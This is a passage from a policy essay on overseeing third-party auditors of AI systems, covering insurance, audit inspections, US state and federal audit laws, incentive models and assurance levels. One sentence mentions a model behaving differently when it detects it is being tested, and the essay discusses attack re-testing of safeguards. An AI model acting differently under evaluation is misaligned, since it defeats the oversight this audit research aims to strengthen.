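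Trout doubts that the market will cover catastrophes unless governments require it. Insurers told Trout that a few of them might offer a few hundred million dollars of cover, at an annual premium of 6% to 10% of the policy limit. A $300 million policy would therefore cost $18 million to $30 million a year. Cover well beyond $500 million would probably be unavailable. Trout proposes requiring only the few most advanced developers to carry about $2 billion of cover for named catastrophic risks, and banning them from using captives, which are insurers owned by the companies they insure. Ideally, the developers would form a mutual, an insurer owned jointly by its policyholders. Trout works for the AI Underwriting Company, which could gain from compulsory insurance but did not fund the research.

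In the earlier example, $2 billion of cover would still leave 98% of the expected harm from a catastrophe uninsured. But insurers may pay more attention to large policies than one would expect from the small share of harm they cover. Trout's contacts said that policies above roughly $100 million receive much closer scrutiny, and an insurer that could lose $2 billion on one customer needs to understand the risk before accidents happen.

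### Overseers who could be hurt themselves

An overseer can have more than money at stake. In *The Skin In The Game Heuristic for Protection Against Tail Events*, Taleb and Sandis (2013) argue that anyone involved in an action that might harm others should risk some harm too. People who share in the gains but not the losses have a reason to hide dangers in rare events, where nobody will see them for years. Taleb and Sandis praise a rule in Hammurabi's code, from about 3,800 years ago, under which a builder would be put to death if a house collapsed and killed its owner. The builder knows the weak points best and can hide them from an inspector, so the rule gives him a reason to fear a collapse. They accept financial penalties as a substitute for physical punishment.

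Exposure can also remove people with bad judgement. Dangerous drivers eventually crash and stop driving, whereas a forecaster who loses nothing by being wrong can go on misleading people indefinitely. This process would be slow for AI evaluators because severe accidents are rare, and it would not work for a global catastrophe, which would hurt careful and careless evaluators alike. Taleb and Sandis acknowledge that exposure may not be enough, citing research on overconfident chief executives who invested heavily in their own companies and took more risk as a result.

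Taleb and Sandis endorse a proposal by the consumer advocate Ralph Nader that people who vote for war, or their relatives, should be subject to the draft. American legislators have in effect faced this situation. In *No Kin In The Game*, McGuirk, Hilger and Miller (2017) compared how legislators with draft-age sons and legislators with daughters of the same age voted on conscription in the US Congress between 1917 and 1974. Since the sex of a child is close to random, the two groups should otherwise have voted alike.

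Legislators with draft-age sons were 7 to 11 percentage points less likely to vote for conscription, which had average support of 58%. A legislator was 12.7 points more likely to support conscription one year after the youngest son became too old for the draft than one year before. McGuirk and colleagues attribute this change to self-interest, because legislators who had learned more about the costs of war would still know about them after their sons became too old. The danger to each son was fairly small, since the researchers estimate that a man who registered for the draft had a 0.2% chance of dying in battle.

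The study is strong evidence that personal exposure changes decisions, but it doesn't show that the exposed legislators made better ones. Some may have rejected a needless war while others denied the country soldiers it needed. Their sons' safety gave them a reason to vote against conscription whether or not the draft was justified. An AI reviewer exposed only to the harm from dangerous releases would likewise have a reason to object to releases too often.

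### Workers, patients and residents as reviewers

A review could give a formal role to people who are already exposed to the harm, instead of exposing experts to it. A nurse may know that colleagues on night shifts ignore a hospital's AI warnings because there are too many. A warehouse worker may know that a scheduling tool allows no time for a broken lift, and a resident may know that a traffic system sends lorries past a school. An evaluator who tests the software in an office could miss all of this.

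People exposed to harm from an AI system are more likely to notice frequent failures than rare ones. Suppose 20 nurses each see 50 patients a week whom an AI tool has ranked by urgency. An error that affects one patient in 200 would come up about five times a week, so the nurses would have a good chance of spotting it, but one that affects one patient in a million would come up about once in 19 years. The nurses also can't tell from ordinary use whether a model behaves differently when it detects that it is being tested, or whether an attacker could extract patients' records from it.

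Some common failures are invisible to the people they harm. A rejected job applicant doesn't know how a hiring tool treated everyone else, so discrimination may appear only when someone combines many applicants' results. Affected people therefore need data from the developer or employer and help analysing it, as well as a chance to take part in meetings about the system.

Their exposure can also bias them for or against a product. The AIDS activists pressed the FDA for speed because waiting was more dangerous for them than for the officials. Workers who expect an AI system to replace them have a reason to call it unsafe even if it works well. Both groups may misjudge how likely the product is to fail, even if they are right about what they stand to lose.

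It would be sensible for affected people to propose tests and describe how they use the system, and for technical evaluators to measure how often it fails. The developer would have to answer each concern in writing, so that outsiders could see whether the review had changed anything. Reviewers would need protection from retaliation, particularly if their employer had bought the system. The panel should include people who would benefit from the system as well as people it might injure, so that it hears arguments against rejecting a useful system as well as against approving a harmful one. The legislators changed their position once their sons were safe, which is also a reason to choose reviewers who will still be affected by the system after they approve it.

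## Licensing, inspecting and re-testing the auditors

A nurse can report that an AI tool fails on the ward, but can't tell whether the auditor that approved the tool ran the tests it charged for. A public body can check this, provided it has the power to license auditors, read their files, repeat some of their tests, publish the results and take licences away.

In the decision model, licensing auditors and checking their work each have little effect without the other. A licence raises L because it gives the auditor something valuable to lose, while reading files and repeating tests raise q, the chance of exposure.

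To punish auditors fairly, a regulator needs evidence from both repeated tests and the auditors' files. Repeating a test can reveal a wrong result, which inspectors can't detect from the files alone. Because a repeated test can't show whether the auditor was careless or unlucky, inspectors also need to check the files to see whether it ran the test and followed up on odd results.

### Inspections of financial auditors

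American accounting firms used to review one another, but after Enron's collapse Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002 to inspect them. The board inspects firms every year if they have more than 100 listed clients, and at least every three years if they have fewer. Inspectors choose some of a firm's audits, read the working papers and question the staff. The board publishes the deficiencies they find without naming the clients, but keeps criticisms of a firm's quality controls confidential if the firm fixes the problems within a year. It can also fine a firm, bar individuals, or revoke the registration that a firm needs to audit listed companies.

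Foreign companies listed in the United States need an auditor registered with the PCAOB, the US audit regulator, but some governments, including China's, refused to let its inspectors in. *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?* (Lamoreaux, 2016) compares auditors the PCAOB could inspect with auditors under the same rules that it could not. Those open to inspection warned more often that a client might not survive, and more often reported serious weaknesses in clients' financial controls. Their clients also showed fewer signs of manipulating their earnings.

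The change in clients' earnings is better evidence that audits improved than the increase in warnings, because it suggests that companies behaved differently. The increase in warnings alone could mean that auditors had become timid. But governments decided which auditors the PCAOB could inspect, so other differences between countries may explain part of the result.

DeFond and Lennox (2017) came closer to distinguishing greater accuracy from greater caution in *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?* American auditors give an opinion on many clients' internal controls, the procedures meant to prevent errors in the accounts. When inspectors found more deficiencies in a firm's audits of these controls, the firm went on to issue more adverse opinions, including more to clients that deserved them because their accounts contained misstatements at the time. Its fees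 also rose, which suggests that it was doing more work. Inspectors show an auditor what it did wrong, whereas legal risk mostly encourages caution. When the Dodd-Frank Act increased credit-rating agencies' legal risk, they issued more false warnings.

Inspection can also reduce the number of auditors. In *The Effect of SOX on Small Auditor Exits and Audit Quality* (2011), DeFond and Lennox found that more than 600 small auditors stopped auditing listed companies after the 2002 reforms. The ones that left were generally of lower quality, and their former clients got stricter audits elsewhere. Accounting had enough other auditors to replace them, but AI has so few specialists that similar exits might leave some risks with no auditor.

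Auditors can defeat inspections if they know which files the inspectors will open. PCAOB staff leaked lists of planned inspections to KPMG. Two of them moved to the firm, and a third was looking for a job there. KPMG employees used the lists to improve working papers before inspectors saw them, and the firm paid a $50 million penalty in 2019. Inspectors of AI auditors will need to keep their samples secret. They will also need limits on taking jobs at the firms they inspect, for the same reasons that auditors need limits on taking jobs at developers.

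### What current laws and bills require

No government yet runs a complete system of this kind for auditors of frontier AI, but several have enacted parts of one. Illinois was the first state to require outside audits of frontier developers, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The requirement starts in January 2028 and covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The auditor checks whether the developer meets the law's requirements for its safety framework, the document that sets out how it manages catastrophic risks. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* notes that the auditor must have demonstrated competence in frontier model safety. Illinois has no licensing process to check that competence beforehand.

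California, by contrast, will oversee auditors without requiring developers to hire them. Under SB 813, the state will designate expert verifiers. A companion law, described in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), creates a public register of AI auditors by January 2029 and bans unregistered auditors from selling audits of compliance with state law. People will be able to report an auditor's misconduct to the agency that runs the register. The agency can investigate, remove the auditor from the register and refer the case to the attorney general.

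AB 1405 also prohibits auditors from seeking or negotiating a job with a company while they are auditing it. Had the law applied, it would have covered the METR evaluator who was discussing a job with Anthropic. An earlier version would also have banned auditors from taking such a job for 12 months after the audit, but legislators removed that clause, so auditors can apply to a company as soon as they finish auditing it.

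Connecticut's pilot is voluntary too. According to Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes independent verification, the state will set safety goals and approve up to five verifiers to judge whether AI products meet them. The University of Connecticut will evaluate the pilot and advise on making it permanent. Virginia has only asked a state commission to study the idea, though the Transparency Coalition, in *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, expects the state's legislators to consider a licensing bill in early 2027.

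The European Union has had notified bodies for decades, but the AI Act requires them for relatively few AI systems. Developers of most systems that the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring tools, may assess their own systems. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models follow separate rules and can sign a code of practice to show how they comply. Those who sign agree to have qualified outside evaluators test their riskiest models, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer searches for an evaluator and can't find one.

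The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the most ambitious American plan, would require an annual compliance audit for every developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending would also have to hire a federally licensed IVO. The IVO would judge whether the developer's precautions were adequate, which is harder than checking whether it had followed its own framework.

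| Law or bill | Who selects and pays | Conflict rules | Who can withdraw approval | After an adverse finding | Legal protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, IVOs (bill) | The developer | IVO must show independence from the AI industry; detailed rules to follow | A new under secretary of commerce | Developer must respond within 14 days; the commerce secretary can suspend a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk | None for the developer; near-total immunity for the IVO |
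| Illinois SB 315 (enacted; audits from 2028) | The developer | No financial interest in each other; no payment by result | No licence to withdraw | Developer publishes a redacted report; attorney general can seek fines for violations | No new right for injured people to sue |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 (enacted; rules due by 2028 and 2029) | The developer, if it wants an audit | No payment by result; no job talks during an audit | Government Operations Agency | No automatic consequence | Courts may consider an audit, but it doesn't settle a case |
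| Connecticut HB 5222 (enacted pilot) | The developer, if it wants verification | Verifiers must be independent | Department of Consumer Protection approves them | No seal of approval | Verification counts as evidence in private lawsuits |
| EU notified bodies (in force; AI duties phasing in) | The developer | Independence from the developer and its competitors; no consultancy | National authorities | No certificate, or suspension of an existing one | None against claims for damages |
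| EU code for general-purpose models (in force; voluntary) | The developer | Evaluators must be independent and qualified | No licence to withdraw | Developer must account for the result in its risk assessment; the Commission can demand changes | Signing can help show compliance and may affect fines |

In every row of the table, the developer still chooses the auditor. Banning fees that depend on the audit's result does not remove the auditor's hope of repeat business. European law goes further than AEF-1, the evaluators' own standard, by also requiring independence from the developer's competitors.

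The FRONTIER Act is still a bill, and was referred to two House committees on 23 July (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). In mid-September, Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported that no AI bill approved by a House committee over the summer had reached the floor. According to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*, OpenAI supports the bill's audit requirement, the first federal mandate of this kind it has backed. The bill would also stop states from imposing their own audit duties on frontier developers. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists the Illinois law among those the bill would override, so Congress could end the country's only mandatory audit of frontier developers before the first one takes place.

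### How the FRONTIER Act would punish a false clearance

The bill would give IVOs an unusually direct incentive to verify models correctly. The government would have to revoke an IVO's licence if models the IVO had verified turned out to lack adequate protection against catastrophic risks. The IVO could keep its licence by showing that it had found the problem and recommended an adequate remedy, but the developer had failed to act. California's grounds for suspension, by contrast, mostly concern how an auditor behaves.

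Other parts of the bill would make faults harder to hide. An IVO would report at least every six months and send each report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not negotiate the wording first. If the IVO learned that an earlier clearance no longer held, it would have seven days to say so. The government could also order a new assessment at any time to "reproduce or validate" earlier findings. However, the bill does not require a different IVO to do the new assessment, and an IVO that checks its own work has a reason to confirm its earlier findings.

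Losing its licence would be almost the only penalty an IVO could face. People injured in a catastrophe could sue it only for death or serious physical injury, and they would have to prove wilful misconduct with clear and convincing evidence. The bill's section on verification sets fines of up to $1 million a day for developers but none for IVOs. These limits avoid the unpredictable damages that might drive auditors away, but the government may not dare to revoke a licence. If only three IVOs have licences and one verifies two of the largest developers, revoking its licence would leave both without a verifier. The government would therefore need milder corrective measures, which the bill lets it set by rule. When Japan suspended ChuoAoyama for two months, the firm lost about a quarter of its listed clients but did not close immediately.

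An IVO would also risk its licence by clearing too much, but not by objecting too much. In the decision model, this raises L and leaves F at zero. Commercial pressure from the developer would push the other way and might cancel out this bias towards objecting. Reducing that pressure and adding a penalty for unfounded objections would be safer than relying on the two to cancel out.

### Legal protection for certified developers

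Governments that make verification voluntary have to give developers a reason to seek it. Early versions of SB 813 would have protected developers from lawsuits if they met a private verifier's standards. The enacted law offers much less, making an audit "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a claim that an AI system caused harm, according to the text in GovBuddy. Verification under Connecticut's pilot likewise helps a company defend itself in private lawsuits. BABL AI, an audit firm, notes that the original version of the pilot did not extend this help to cases brought by the state.

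Weil objects that a full shield replaces a developer's broad reason to reduce harm with a narrow reason to do whatever earns the certificate. Suppose a developer expects to pay $30 million a year in damages, and a $2 million precaution would reduce this to $25 million. Without a shield, the developer gains $3 million by taking the precaution. With a full shield, it would pay no damages either way, so it takes the precaution only if the verifier requires it. If certification only halved the developer's chance of losing in court, the precaution would still save $2.5 million in damages, which is more than it costs.

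The shield also affects the verifier's incentives. If a certificate saves a developer $30 million a year, the developer has more reason to shop for a lenient verifier, so a strict one would lose clients faster. That reason is weaker if the certificate is only evidence for a court to weigh. A judge can also ask what the auditor examined, and give the certificate little weight if the auditor looked only at documents.

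### Regulatory markets and the problem of who checks the verifiers

Most of these plans come from an idea that the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield calls regulatory markets. The government decides what outcomes it wants, such as a maximum rate for a given kind of failure, and licenses private regulators to achieve them. Developers must buy oversight from one of these regulators, which compete to find cheaper and better methods. The policy analyst Dean Ball, who compares the arrangement to bank supervision, proposed a version called private governance, and Fathom turned it into model legislation.

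Supporters of private verifiers argue that legislators understand frontier AI less well than the companies do, and that fixed rules would soon be out of date. A private verifier can pay specialists more than a government can and change its tests without waiting for a new law. The comparison with banking is only partly reassuring, because state and federal examiners gave the same banks different ratings while using the same rules.

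Weil's main objection is that to license verifiers and keep them honest, the government needs enough expertise to question their technical judgements and enough independence to resist powerful companies. A government with both, Weil argues, would have much less reason to hand verification to anyone else. Weil would therefore give the job to insurers.

A government that could never staff a full inspectorate can still hire a small, expert team to check a sample of the auditors' work, which takes far fewer people than doing all of it. If 30 models a year each need five specialists for three months, the reviews take 37.5 person-years. Repeating a fifth of the tests in a fifth of those reviews would take about 1.5 person-years. In Gujarat, the colleges repeated only a fifth of the auditors' readings.

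This reply works for tests that somebody can repeat, but not for broad judgements. Under the FRONTIER Act, an IVO must decide whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. To revoke a licence for getting this wrong, officials would have to make the same judgement, which is the difficulty Weil describes. They would have a stronger case for revoking a licence if a safeguard that the IVO reported as working failed when somebody else tested it.

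Re-testing even a sample takes staff and money. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out that the bill creates the office of under secretary in a single line of its definitions. The under secretary would then have 180 days to write rules on licensing verifiers, conflicts of interest and the loss of a licence. The bill lets the office charge developers for the cost of registering them, but its section on verification provides no similar fee for overseeing verifiers. An underfunded office might approve verifiers' paperwork without ever repeating their tests.

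### Paying verifiers to stay vigilant

A government could also pay private regulators for good work, but the obvious method, a bounty paid only for catching unsafe behaviour, can fail. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) uses evolutionary game theory to model a regulatory market in which companies and regulators gradually copy whichever strategies bring the highest payoffs. It compares the bounty with a "vigilant incentive", under which the government pays a regulator unless it discovers that the regulator missed unsafe behaviour it should have caught.

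Bounties fail in the model because companies learn how much effort their regulator makes and adjust to it. In an invented example, a thorough review costs a regulator $200,000 more than a superficial one. The developer behaves safely if it expects a thorough review and cuts corners otherwise. A superficial review catches the problem only 10% of the time.

With a bounty of $1 million, the thorough regulator deters the developer from misconduct, so it finds nothing and loses the $200,000. The superficial regulator collects an average of $100,000. Regulators therefore stop being thorough, and developers keep cutting corners.

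Now suppose the government pays $500,000 for every review and withholds it when it discovers a missed violation. The thorough regulator keeps $300,000 after its extra costs. The superficial one misses 90% of violations, so if the government discovers a share s of those misses, it can expect:

$500,000 × (1 − 0.9s)

Thoroughness is profitable for a regulator only if the government discovers more than about 44% of the misses. If the payment at stake were $2 million, the threshold would be about 11%. A vigilant incentive therefore depends on somebody re-testing systems that regulators have passed. The government must also keep paying when nothing goes wrong, which may be hard to defend in a budget debate.

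The result comes from a model rather than a trial, and real companies may not know how hard a regulator is looking. The payment rule would also need to penalize false alarms. To do this, the government would have to re-test some of the systems that regulators had failed and also withhold pay for unfounded failures.

### How much assurance an audit gives

A regulator can't judge whether an auditor did enough without knowing what kind of audit it promised. A two-week audit of a finished model and a year-long audit inside the company can both end in a report that the developer's claims are accurate. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, to distinguish such audits. At AAL-1, an auditor examines particular systems for a limited time. At higher levels, the auditor gets more access and relies less on the company's word. AAL-4 requires continuous verification that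 should hold up even if the company tries to deceive the auditor.

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a starting point for frontier developers generally and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. They also recommend developing the methods that auditors still lack for the highest levels, increasing the number of auditors without lowering quality, and setting standards that keep audits from becoming a checkbox exercise.

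Levels would help with sanctions as well as labelling. An auditor that promised AAL-1 should not lose its licence for missing a fraud that only AAL-4 could have caught, but it should lose it if it sold an AAL-2 audit and did only AAL-1 work. The risks are that the public will read any level as "safe" and that developers will buy the lowest level the law accepts. California considered a related scheme with minimum and advanced safety standards, according to a State Assembly analysis, but the enacted law has no such tiers.

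### One review from assignment to sanction

These measures could work together as follows. A developer that wants to release a model submits its claims about the model to the regulator, including that its safeguards block at least 95% of a defined class of attacks. The regulator has licensed eight audit firms. It excludes two because their staff have worked for the developer or its competitors in the past four years, and picks one of the remaining six at random. A compulsory levy on developers funds the firm's fee. For some risks only one or two firms may be qualified, in which case random selection makes little difference and the developer will know which firm to expect.

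The developer must give the firm the access its assurance level requires, and deposit a copy of the model with the regulator so that others can test the same version later. After eight weeks the firm reports that the safeguards block 97% of attacks, and estimates a 15% chance that a re-test will put the figure below 95%. The developer and the regulator receive the report at the same time. If the firm had found a fault, the developer would have had 14 days to say what it would change, and the regulator could have delayed the release. Without the regulator's power to delay, the developer could publish a reply and launch without fixing the fault.

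The regulator then secretly selects one review in five for a re-test, including some in which the auditor objected. A different team repeats some of the tests on the deposited copy and adds its own attacks, because repeating a bad test exactly would only confirm the wrong answer. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) warns that evaluations often don't measure what assessors want them to.

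Suppose a re-test exposes three-quarters of the errors it looks for. An auditor's chance of exposure is then 15%. If a false clearance costs it $4 million in lost fees and suspended work, its expected loss is $600,000. If an unfounded objection costs it $1 million, its expected loss is $150,000. With no business to lose, the firm objects when it thinks there is more than a 20% chance that the claim is false:

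0.15 / (0.60 + 0.15) = 20%

That figure changes if the firm still depends on the developer. If the firm also hopes to sell the developer consulting work, and an objection would cost it an expected $150,000 of that work, its threshold doubles to 40%. The licence should therefore forbid such work for several years.

These penalties would make the firm report the problems it finds, but they wouldn't make it search hard enough for them. The $300,000 test from the earlier examples would save this firm only about $30,000 per review in expected penalties. The regulator therefore has to require the test, include its cost in the fee, and inspect the raw results to check that the firm ran it.

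In this case the re-test finds that the safeguards block only 81% of attacks, and a third team confirms the figure. Inspectors then read the firm's files. If they find that the firm ran every required test and that the new attacks were unknown at the time, the regulator records the error in the firm's public track record, corrects the clearance and makes all auditors use the new attacks. If the firm skipped tests and made up the results, it loses its fee and can't take new work for six months. The firm loses its licence for concealment or repeated failures, and the individuals who signed the report remain banned even if they move to another firm.

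The developer has to fix the safeguards or restrict the model, which by then may have been on sale for weeks. Re-testing before release would protect the public better but would delay every system in the sample. The regulator may also be reluctant to act on its findings, because suspending one of eight firms casts doubt on every other system that firm has cleared, perhaps including some that the government uses. A law could reduce the temptation to stay quiet by requiring the regulator to publish each re-test result within 60 days, with its reasons for imposing a sanction or not.
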